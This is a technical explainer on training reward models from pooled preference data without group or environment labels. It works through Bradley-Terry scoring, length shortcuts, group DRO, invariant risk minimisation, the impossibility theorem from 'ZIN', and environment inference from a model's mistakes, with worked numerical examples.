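# Robust reward learning from preference data without environment or group labels

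## What does a reward model learn from pooled preference data?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train large language models to give answers that people prefer, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model itself is trained on comparisons rather than on correct scores. A person, or another language model acting as judge, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, which gives a preference pair of one chosen and one rejected answer. The pairs usually reach the developer as a single pool, with no record of the source, rater or situation behind each one. The goal of robust reward learning is a reward model that ranks answers well in every important part of that pool, including small parts and parts that nobody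 has identified.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large gap gives a probability close to one. The margin, Δ, of a preference pair is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss −log σ(Δ). If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the margin is 1, the model gives the observed choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the margin would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The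 loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. A negative margin is an error, and its loss grows almost in proportion to its size.

According to Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, this model assumes that every answer has a fixed true value. It also assumes that a randomly drawn rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the larger sum, and that the difference between the two biases follows the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. These personal biases cancel out over many comparisons, but a taste that most raters share, such as a preference for longer answers, pushes the labels in the same direction every time and ends up in the score. Where groups of raters want opposite things, the fitted score implicitly resolves the conflict, like a "hidden social welfare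 function" (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

Training a reward model on preference pairs is binary classification. The input is a pair of answers, the label records which one won, and the prediction is the sign of the score difference. If the score is a weighted sum of measurable features, r = w · f(x, y), then the margin is w · (f(chosen) − f(rejected)), and minimising the loss is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. Sun and colleagues trace this special case to work from 1973 and show that a neural reward model also reduces to a classifier with the standard cross-entropy loss. Because the loss depends only on score differences, adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change it, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Pairs with negative margins are the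 reward model's misclassified examples, so robustness methods that work on a classifier's misclassified examples can be tried on these pairs.

The trained reward model then stands in for the human judge. In RLHF, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, set it out, a language model π learns to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the second term, a measure of distance between probability distributions, keeps π near its starting point π₀. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several sampled answers, to filter training data and to search automatically for harmful outputs. Each of these uses selects for high scores, and therefore also for whatever the score wrongly rewards. Citing earlier experiments, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that RLHF dramatically amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

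### How a good average can hide a failing group

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the mean loss over all n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ. Every example has the same weight, so a small set of examples has little influence. For example, some superficial feature might point to the chosen answer in 95 of 100 preference pairs. A reward model that relies on this feature alone, with a margin of 3 on the 95 pairs and −3 on the other five, has an average loss of 0.95 × 0.049 + 0.05 × 3.049 = 0.20. A second reward model that ranks all 100 pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on each, has an average loss of 0.31. The first model is therefore better by the ERM criterion, although it gets all five exceptional pairs wrong.

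The feature in this example is spurious, meaning it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Many writers call such a feature a shortcut. The standard test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake and 95% of the landbirds against a forest, so the background alone predicts the label for 95% of the images. Bird type and background together define four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

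*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports an ERM-trained network's accuracy on each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The average is still 97.3%. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the training data, so mistakes on them lower the average by only a third of a percentage point. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is more informative, and here it is 72.6%. Sagawa and colleagues, with different training settings, also measured 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst group. Their network had fitted every training image, including those from rare groups, and the weakness appeared only on new images. The toy calculation above therefore explains only part of the weakness in large networks, and how far reward models memorise their pairs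 in the same way is a separate question.

Length is the best-studied counterpart in preference data. In most pairs the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and the neglected group is the pairs where the longer answer is worse. There are two groups here rather than four, because swapping the two answers of a pair also swaps its label. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary reward models on 30,000 samples from a public dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic and tested them on each group separately.

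| Base model | Overall accuracy | Chosen answer longer | Chosen answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.14% | 80.72% | 56.88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 66.42% | 80.86% | 47.63% |

On the second base model, the reward model is right less than half the time when the better answer is the shorter one. The chosen answer is longer in only 58% of the pairs, so a shortcut can evidently do harm without being right 95% of the time. In the same experiment, when Zhao and colleagues corrected the Qwen model for length, accuracy rose by almost nine points on the shorter-chosen pairs and fell by seven on the longer-chosen pairs, but overall accuracy only moved from 70.14% to 69.75%. Anyone selecting by overall accuracy would have kept the uncorrected model. The correction also shortened the answers selected downstream. When the Gemma reward models picked the best of eight answers, the average length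 was 756 characters before the correction and 534 after it.

The direction of the shortcut also varies between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with a correct one in two versions, concise (171 words on average) and padded (477 words). All five reward models they examined responded to length. An older model favoured the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it and even ranked concise wrong answers above correct ones. These newer models therefore serve the opposite group badly.

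### Two remedies that need labels

If each training example carries a group label, there is a direct remedy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g; θ), where L(g; θ) is the mean loss on group g for a model with parameters θ.

In the toy example, the model that relies on the superficial feature has a worst-group loss of 3.05 and the other model has 0.31, so their ranking reverses. Sagawa and colleagues define the objective as the highest expected loss over all possible mixtures of the groups. The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of group losses, so the maximum always falls on a single group. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore has a low loss whatever the groups' proportions. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from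 72.6% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%.

The second remedy starts from environments, meaning sources or conditions of data collection across which some correlations change and others stay fixed. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with photographs of cows, 80% of them on green pasture in one country and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass is strong, but its strength varies, which marks it as spurious. The shape of a cow is an invariant feature, one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w on top of it is the best possible one in all environments at once:

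minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being optimal for Φ in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the mean loss in environment e. Solving this exactly would mean running one optimisation inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the final score, fixes w at the number 1, and adds a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + γ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The derivative shows whether an environment's loss would fall if all the scores were scaled up or down slightly. If it would, the model is not optimal for that environment, and the penalty is positive. The constant γ weights the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

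To see how the penalty works on preference pairs, suppose two sources supply equally many. The longer answer wins 90% of the time in the first source and 80% in the second, while the more accurate answer wins 85% of the time in both. A score based on length alone gives a margin of +m when the longer answer won and −m when it lost. If the longer answer wins a share p of the pairs, the loss is smallest at m = log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the first source and 1.39 for the second. Training on the pooled pairs gives m = 1.73. At that value the derivative, m(σ(m) − p), is −0.087 in the first source and +0.087 in the second, and the penalty is 0.015γ. Training a score based on accuracy alone also gives 1.73, but its derivative is zero in both sources, so there is no penalty. Both features predict 85% of the pooled preferences correctly, so distinguishing them requires the division by source.

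Groups and environments are therefore not interchangeable. Group DRO with the two sources as its groups would not push the model to discard length, because length helps in both sources. It would need groups defined by whether the longer answer won. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, minimising the worst environment's error is equivalent to ordinary training with some set of weights on the environments. However, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) note in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* that IRM's guarantees require a linear data-generating process and many environments, and that neither IRM nor its relatives consistently beat ERM in a careful comparison on image tasks.

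### Why the labels are usually missing

Preference datasets rarely contain what either remedy needs. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), like most of the field, define an example as a prompt, a preferred answer and another answer, without a source or a rater. Sometimes the information existed but the training procedure ignores it. *IdeaReward* (2026) describes a reward model for research ideas trained on 19,670 pairs from peer reviews, citation counts and synthetic comparisons. These sources could easily reward different things, but a single Bradley–Terry loss averages over all of them. In other cases, privacy rules or cost prevent anyone from recording who made a judgement. Arjovsky and colleagues add that researchers routinely shuffle their data, which destroys the evidence of how correlations vary between sources.

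Group labels raise a different difficulty because someone must first identify the shortcut. Length is easy to label by counting words, and *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits its data into pairs with a longer chosen answer and pairs with a shorter one to balance them. Flattery and tone are harder to measure, and Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, observe that such labels are often hard to acquire for preference data. Nobody can label a shortcut that has not been noticed. As recently as 2026, Fein and colleagues described two biases that earlier work had not characterised, one towards the writing style of particular language models and one towards the position of an answer.

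Three families of methods try to work without environment or group labels. Environment inference, which Creager and colleagues proposed, uses a first model's mistakes to sort the training examples into artificial environments, then applies IRM or group DRO to them. Error upweighting, which Liu and colleagues reduced to its simplest form, trains one model, then trains a second in which the examples the first got wrong count several times. Adversarial reweighting, which Mandal and colleagues applied to reward models, minimises a weighted loss while shifting weight, within a set limit, towards the examples with the highest current loss. Each method treats a model's failure on a pair as a sign that the pair belongs to a neglected group, but a wrong preference label can produce the same failure.

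## Can pooled data show which features are safe to rely on?

Pooled data alone cannot show which features will stay reliable elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *ZIN* for any method that is given only inputs and labels. Their argument starts from an example with two features and a label, and the example carries over directly to preference pairs.

### The length-and-accuracy example

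Suppose that in every preference pair one answer is more accurate and one is longer. These may be the same answer or different ones. Each feature then points to one of the two answers, and it agrees with the label if that answer is the chosen one. There are four kinds of pair:

| More accurate answer | Longer answer | Share of pairs | Margin after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Chosen | 63.75% | 2.83 |
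| Chosen | Rejected | 11.25% | −0.64 |
| Rejected | Chosen | 21.25% | 0.64 |
| Rejected | Rejected | 3.75% | −2.83 |

Accuracy agrees with the label in 63.75 + 11.25 = 75% of the pairs, and length in 63.75 + 21.25 = 85%. Ordinary training uses both features. If each counts as +1 when it points to the chosen answer and −1 when it points to the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the margin is 1.10 × accuracy + 1.73 × length. The reward model therefore prefers the longer answer whenever the two features conflict, and it is wrong on the 15% of pairs in which the longer answer was rejected.

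### Two stories behind one table

In the accuracy story, raters pick the more accurate answer 75% of the time in both sources. Length plays no part in their decision. It becomes linked to the label afterwards, for example because raters expand the answer they picked before storing the pair. They do this more often in source B than in source A, so the chosen answer is longer in 80% of pairs from A and 90% of pairs from B.

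In the length story, raters in both sources pick the longer answer 85% of the time and ignore accuracy. Someone then corrects mistakes in the chosen answers, more thoroughly in source A. As a result, the chosen answer is the more accurate one in 80% of pairs from source A and 70% from source B.

Within a source, the share of each kind of pair is the product of the two features' probabilities. In source A of the accuracy story, for instance, both features point to the chosen answer in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the pairs. If the two sources supply equally many pairs, the pooled share is the average of the two sources' shares.

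| Features that point to the chosen answer | Accuracy story: source A | Accuracy story: source B | Length story: source A | Length story: source B | Pooled, in either story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60.0% | 67.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Accuracy only | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Length only | 20.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

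Both stories predict every pooled share exactly, so more pairs would not help us choose between them. Someone who thought the accuracy story was twice as likely as the length story before seeing the data should still think so after seeing a million pairs.

The choice matters when the reward model is applied to a new source. In the accuracy story, length might agree with the label only 10% of the time there. A reward model that follows length would then rank 10% of the pairs correctly, and one that follows accuracy would rank 75% correctly. In the length story, accuracy might be the feature that agrees only 10% of the time, so the model that follows length would rank 85% correctly and the one that follows accuracy 10%. Tossing a coin whenever the features conflict doesn't help much, since it gives 42.5% in the accuracy story and 47.5% in the length story, both worse than guessing on every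 pair.

If each pair's source were recorded, we could tell the two stories apart by counting how often each feature agrees with the label in each source. The IRMv1 penalty responds to the same difference, so it penalizes length in the accuracy story and accuracy in the length story.

### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues prove a theorem that extends this example to pooled data in general. They assume that the invariant features are the direct causes of the label and that all other features are spurious. The input may mix the two kinds together, as long as no information is lost. They prove that there is always a different division into invariant and spurious features that generates exactly the same pooled distribution but counts at least one of the spurious features as invariant.

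The proof reverses the order in which the data arise. It takes the spurious features X_s as given, draws the label Y from its distribution conditional on them, and then draws the formerly invariant features X_v conditional on both. By the chain rule of probability,

P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y),

which is the distribution it started from. Applied to the accuracy story, this procedure produces the length story: length points to either answer with probability one half, the label agrees with length 85% of the time, and accuracy agrees with the label 75% of the time. Letting that last figure vary between 80% and 70% supplies the two sources. Because the theorem concerns the distribution itself rather than a sample from it, a larger dataset or a larger network cannot get round it.

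Lin and colleagues show that an algorithm searching for a revealing way to split the data cannot reliably recover the missing environments when any split is allowed. If the split can depend on the label, the algorithm can put all the pairs in which answer A won into one environment and all those in which answer B won into the other. The label is then constant within each environment, so even an invariant feature's relation to the label seems to change. The same problem arises when each example gets its own freely chosen weight, as in the environment inference method that Creager and colleagues proposed (EIIL).

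A stable feature is also not necessarily one that developers want in a reward model. If raters everywhere like longer answers, length directly causes their choices, so it counts as invariant under the definition that Lin and colleagues use, and even perfect source labels would not remove it.

### The same test with coloured digits

Lin and colleagues also tested the two stories on images. The accuracy story corresponds to Coloured MNIST (CMNIST), which Arjovsky and colleagues built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023), the task is to separate digits below 5 from the rest. The stable feature is the digit's shape, which predicts the label only 75% of the time because some labels are deliberately wrong. The shortcut is the digit's colour, red or green, which agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment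 and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

MCOLOR, a dataset built by Lin and colleagues, is a counterpart to the length example. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape agrees 80% and 70% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. Once the training environments are pooled, the two datasets have the same distribution.

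The table compares ordinary training, IRM with environment labels, and two methods that work without those labels, EIIL and Learning from Failure (LfF). LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table also includes a model trained on the stable feature alone.

| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST, training | CMNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
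|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature only | Not needed | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL does as well as IRM on CMNIST without using environment labels, but on MCOLOR its test accuracy falls to 17.8%, far below ordinary training. It evidently learned shape on both datasets, since its training accuracies of 72.5% and 74.0% are close to what shape alone can achieve. Every method without environment labels reaches nearly the same training accuracy on both datasets, as expected if the pooled data are the same. Only IRM, which had the labels, learned something different on each dataset.

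*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) added two versions in which shape is the stronger feature in the pooled data, agreeing with the label 85% of the time against 75% for colour. It compared ordinary training with its own method, XRM. XRM infers environments from the mistakes that two networks make on data they were not trained on, then applies group DRO. When shape was stable, XRM reached 71% on CMNIST and 82% on the version with strong shape, against 37% and 67% for ordinary training. When colour was stable, ordinary training did better, reaching 85% on MCOLOR and 75% on the version with strong shape, against 57% and 40% for XRM.

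The winner therefore depended on whether the stable feature was harder to learn, not on which feature was the stronger predictor. In preference data, length is easy to measure and accuracy is hard to judge, so a method of this kind would tend to favour accuracy. Most developers would welcome that preference, but the four-cell table does not justify it. Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and recommend XRM for problems where the feature learned fastest is the one to ignore.

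### What each family has to assume

A method can still succeed on a particular dataset. The theorem implies that any such success depends on an assumption from outside the pooled data, and that the same assumption will give wrong results on some other dataset with the same distribution.

Environment inference assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues state that their analysis requires either advance knowledge of that feature or a reference model that extracts it. They found that ordinary training on CMNIST produces a model close to one that uses only colour, which explains why EIIL succeeds there. When the first model uses a mixture of features, as it does on Waterbirds, the guarantee no longer holds, though the inferred environments may still be useful.

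A simulation by Lin and colleagues shows that this assumption can fail abruptly. The spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other, or about 85% overall. When the stable feature was right 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 25.8% under ordinary training to 49.2%. When the stable feature was right 90% of the time, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. The likely reason is that the stable feature was now the better predictor, so the first model relied on it and EIIL then treated it as the shortcut. Results on real data were also mixed. On satellite images from an unseen continent, EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%, but it doubled the average test error in predicting house prices.

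Error upweighting assumes that a first model's mistakes mark the neglected cases. In the length-and-accuracy example, it gives more weight to the 15% of pairs in which the longer answer lost. This correction is right in the accuracy story but not in the length story. To make the assumption more plausible, developers keep the first model simple. According to Pezeshki and colleagues, some use a small network, some penalise large weights, some stop training early, and LfF changes the loss so that the model concentrates on easy examples. These techniques all rely on the shortcut being easier to learn than the feature that matters.

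Networks sometimes learn a spurious feature faster than the core feature, but not always. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows that a simplified network learns the spurious feature faster at first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. At α = 0.85, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.4 times as strong as the core one. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) constructs data in which a network learns both features at the same time, and finds that methods that rely on separate learning phases can then fail completely. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explicitly assumes that a model becomes biased only when the spurious features are stronger than the core ones, which it calls the "strong spurious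 assumption".

Adversarial reweighting needs no first model, but it assumes that the situations worth protecting lie within a set distance of the pooled data. The two unfavourable new sources described above both reweight the same four cells. If length agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the pairs in which the longer answer lost make up 90% of the data instead of 15%, so they count six times as much. If accuracy agrees only 10% of the time, the pairs in which the more accurate answer lost count 3.6 times as much. Any cap on the weights that is loose enough to allow the failure of length therefore also allows the failure of accuracy. This means the method cannot identify which feature is stable, though it can hedge between them.

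### Attempts to weaken the theorem, and harder limits

*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for graphs, such as diagrams of molecules. Each graph has an invariant part and a spurious part. In one example, the invariant part differs from the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part differs from it 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After pooling, both parts differ from the label 20% of the time. Swapping their roles leaves the pooled data unchanged, so any algorithm given only that data must fail in one of the two cases.

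To exclude such cases, Chen and colleagues add two assumptions. Each spurious part's relation to the label must differ between at least two environments, and the same part, invariant or spurious, must have the stronger link to the label in every environment. The second assumption does not seem to resolve the counterexample in *ZIN*, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In the accuracy story, length agrees with the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other, and accuracy agrees 75% of the time in both. In the length story, length agrees 85% of the time in both sources, and accuracy agrees 80% in one and 70% in the other. Length has the stronger link in both sources of both stories, so the two stories satisfy the assumption and still produce the same table.

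The method they propose, GALA, trains an assistant model, separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, and looks for the part of the graph that carries the same information about the label in both sets. Its guarantee also requires that the spurious parts in the two sets share no information once the label is known, which is in effect an assumption about the assistant. GALA performs well in their tests, reaching 72.5% accuracy, against 42.7% for ordinary training, when the invariant part had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious part 0.9. However, the tests never swap the roles of the two parts while keeping the pooled data the same, as the comparison of CMNIST with MCOLOR does.

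*Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) offers a more substantial way round the theorem. Real inputs often contain features unrelated to the label but related to the shortcut. The topic of a prompt might be one, if longer answers win more often on travel questions than on programming questions. Tan and colleagues prove that such features can be used to define environments and identify the invariant features, provided that they expose every spurious feature and that the data are "faithful". Faithfulness means that any independence between variables in the data comes from the causal structure, not from influences that happen to cancel out. This assumption rules out some of the alternative explanations that the theorem allows.

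But preference pairs can easily violate faithfulness. When the two answers appear in random order, the topic of a prompt cannot predict whether answer A or answer B won, so every property of the prompt passes the independence test. Yet raters may judge accuracy well on programming questions and badly on medical ones. Splitting the data by topic would then make accuracy look unstable, and the method might discard it. *ZIN* avoids this risk by relying on people to choose suitable extra variables based on what they know about the data.

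Even environment labels are not always enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. If the shifts are identical, as when length agrees with the label 85% of the time in both sources, the invariant features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In one of the paper's settings, the number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the data required. A few very different sources can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

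Zhou and colleagues also construct problems in which two labelled environments contain enough information to identify the invariant feature, but the only known way to find it is an exhaustive search that takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm would contradict their assumption that a related search problem has no efficient solution. This is a worst-case result, and the invariant feature may be much easier to find in real preference data.

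*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a reward model's learned representation can isolate the factors that determine the reward, but this proof also assumes that the spurious factors vary sufficiently across several environments.

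## How can environments be inferred from a model's mistakes?

Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) starts with a model that relies on a shortcut and searches for the two-way split of the data that makes this reliance most damaging. IRM or group DRO then treats the two parts as if they were labelled environments. Creager and colleagues designed EIIL for ordinary classifiers and did not test it on reward models. However, a reward model's loss is also a classification loss, so we can work out what EIIL would do with preference pairs.

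### The four steps

EIIL first keeps a model fixed and searches for environments that make the IRMv1 penalty high. It then keeps those environments fixed and trains a model that makes the penalty low.

1. Train a reference model, usually with ERM on the pooled data.
2. Freeze the reference model. Give each training example i a probability qᵢ(1) of belonging to environment 1 and qᵢ(2) = 1 − qᵢ(1) of belonging to environment 2, with random starting values.
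3. Adjust these probabilities by gradient ascent to maximise

 C(q) = |dR₁(w)/dw| + |dR₂(w)/dw| at w = 1, where Rₑ(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(w · s(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Here s(xᵢ) is the reference model's output, ℓ is the loss and N is the number of examples in the whole dataset.
4. The method samples an environment for each example from its probabilities, then trains a new model from scratch on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

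Step 3 changes only one number per example and needs the reference model's outputs just once, so it adds little computation for large models. Together, step 3 and the reference model increased training time on Waterbirds from 4.716 to 4.737 hours. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but saw no benefit.

The search aims for a high penalty because IRM can remove a shortcut only if its strength differs between environments. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of IRM on text classification, varies the strength of the shortcuts across its training environments.

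### The most revealing split

IRM aims for a representation Φ that satisfies

E[y | Φ(x) = h, environment 1] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, environment 2] for every value h.

Examples with the same model output should have the same mean label in both environments. The average absolute difference between the two means measures how badly a model violates this condition. With labels of 0 and 1, this average is at most 1.

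Creager and colleagues identify a split that reaches the maximum (Proposition 1). Suppose the reference model predicts the label y from a spurious feature z alone. The worst split for this model puts every example with y = z in one environment and every example with y ≠ z in the other. When z = 1, the label is always 1 in the first environment and always 0 in the second, and the reverse holds when z = 0, so the gap is 1 for every example. Since the model predicts z, this split also separates its correct predictions from its mistakes.

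On CMNIST, the split in Proposition 1 gives a much stronger signal than the original environment labels, which explains how inferred environments can work better than real ones. For a model that uses only colour, the gap is 0.1 with the original labels (the difference between 80% and 90% agreement) and 1 with the split.

For large datasets, a shortcut replaces the gradient search. It sorts examples into bins with similar reference-model outputs, then splits each bin by label, sending one label to environment 1 and the other to environment 2. Creager and colleagues prove that for binary labels this split maximises both the gap and a binned version of the IRMv1 penalty. When the reference model is so confident that its outputs fall into only two bins, they treat the procedure as equivalent to splitting the data by whether the model was right. On CMNIST, the binned version reached 69.0% test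 accuracy, against 68.4% for the gradient search.

### What happens to preference pairs

The following derivation is not in the EIIL paper. For a preference pair with margin Δ, multiplying all scores by w changes the Bradley–Terry loss to −log σ(wΔ). Its derivative at w = 1 is −Δ · σ(−Δ), which is the pair's contribution to the penalty gradient.

| Margin Δ | Contribution −Δ · σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.03 |
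| 2 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 |
| −0.5 | +0.31 |
| −2 | +1.76 |
| −5 | +4.97 |

Correctly ordered pairs contribute negative numbers and wrongly ordered pairs contribute positive ones, so they partly cancel if an environment contains both. C(q) can never exceed the average absolute contribution, and it reaches this maximum when all the correctly ordered pairs are in one environment and all the wrongly ordered pairs are in the other. So for a reward model, splitting the pairs by the sign of the margin solves EIIL's search exactly.

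The binning shortcut of splitting by label doesn't help IRM if the two answers in each pair appear in random order. This split puts the pairs that answer A won in one environment and the pairs that answer B won in the other. Swapping the answers' labels turns one environment into the other, so a reward model has the same expected loss and the same derivative in both. The environments therefore don't differ in a way IRM can use, and developers should split by errors instead.

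We can now apply the method to the length-and-accuracy example. Suppose the reference model scores answers by length alone. It ranks a pair correctly whenever the longer answer was chosen, which gives the following environments:

| | Environment 1: model right | Environment 2: model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all pairs | 85% | 15% |
| Longer answer chosen | 100% | 0% |
| More accurate answer chosen | 75% | 75% |

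The last row follows from the original table, since 63.75/85 and 11.25/15 are both 75%. Accuracy has the same relation to the label in both environments, while length's relation to the label reverses completely. For a score based on length alone, with the usual margin of ±1.73, the IRMv1 penalty is 2.24γ, about 150 times the 0.015γ obtained with the two real sources in the accuracy example.

A score based on accuracy alone, with a margin of ±1.10, has no penalty. The only other combination of the two features that avoids the penalty gives every answer the same score and has a higher average loss (0.69 against 0.56). Group DRO also selects accuracy. The worst-environment loss is 0.56 with accuracy alone and 1.52 for the model that ordinary training produces from both features.

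The calculation is the same in both stories, so EIIL discards length either way. This removes the shortcut in the accuracy story, but in the length story it removes the stable feature, as happened on MCOLOR. If the reference model had used accuracy instead, length would have agreed with the label in 85% of the pairs in both environments, and IRM would have selected length.

The result is the same whether the reference model prefers shorter or longer answers. If it prefers shorter ones, its mistakes are the pairs in which the longer answer won, so the two environments swap places. This is useful because some newer reward models penalise length, as Fein and colleagues found.

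The reference model can also give some weight to accuracy. Ordinary training here produces a model that uses both features but ranks by length whenever they conflict. It therefore makes exactly the same mistakes as the model that uses length alone, and the inferred environments are the same.

Real data would rarely divide so neatly. The accuracies that Zhao and colleagues measured for their Qwen reward model imply that if the test pairs were split by whether the model ranked them correctly, length would agree with the label 64% of the time in one environment and 36% in the other. That is still a large contrast, but many of the mistakes must have causes other than length. Any feature that helped the model rank pairs correctly would also tend to agree with the label more often in the environment where the model was right, so IRM could penalise useful features along with the shortcut.

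A correlation between the two features causes a similar problem, even with a reference model that uses only length. Suppose accuracy agrees with the label in 80% of the pairs where the longer answer won and 47% of those where it lost. The overall agreement rate is still 75%, but it now differs sharply between the inferred environments. This could easily happen if longer answers contain more correct information.

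### Results on images and text

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on three datasets with environment or group labels, but withheld those labels from EIIL during training. The last column shows a method that used the labels.

| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | Method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
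| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

For CMNIST, "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) pooled 50,000 training images from the two environments, trained a small network with ERM as the reference model, and used IRM in the final step. EIIL did slightly better than IRM did with the original environment labels, although the three-point difference is similar to the variation between runs.

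On Waterbirds, EIIL put most images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land into the same environment, without labels marking which images these were. Group DRO was the final step, and average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. The reference model had trained for just one epoch (one pass through the data). EIIL did less well with reference models trained for longer, probably because a network relies most on the background early in training.

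The derivation for preference pairs suggests another reason to stop training early. A large network can eventually fit every training example. If a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, every contribution is negative and nothing cancels, so C(q) is the same for every split and can't guide the search.

CivilComments is a collection of online comments, and the task is to decide whether each one is toxic. Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, such as religions or ethnicities. In the experiment, DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, was trained on 269,038 comments split into environments by a model's errors. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 90.5%.

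This result looks the most relevant to reward models because it involves text and a fairly large dataset, but it doesn't show that a model's mistakes can be used to identify which identity groups it performs badly on. Creager and colleagues report in an appendix that the reference model they selected was a constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every comment. Its mistakes were therefore all the comments of the other class, which made EIIL equivalent to group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the two groups. The gain shows only that balancing the classes helped. Creager and colleagues also used group-labelled validation data to choose the settings, including those of the reference model.

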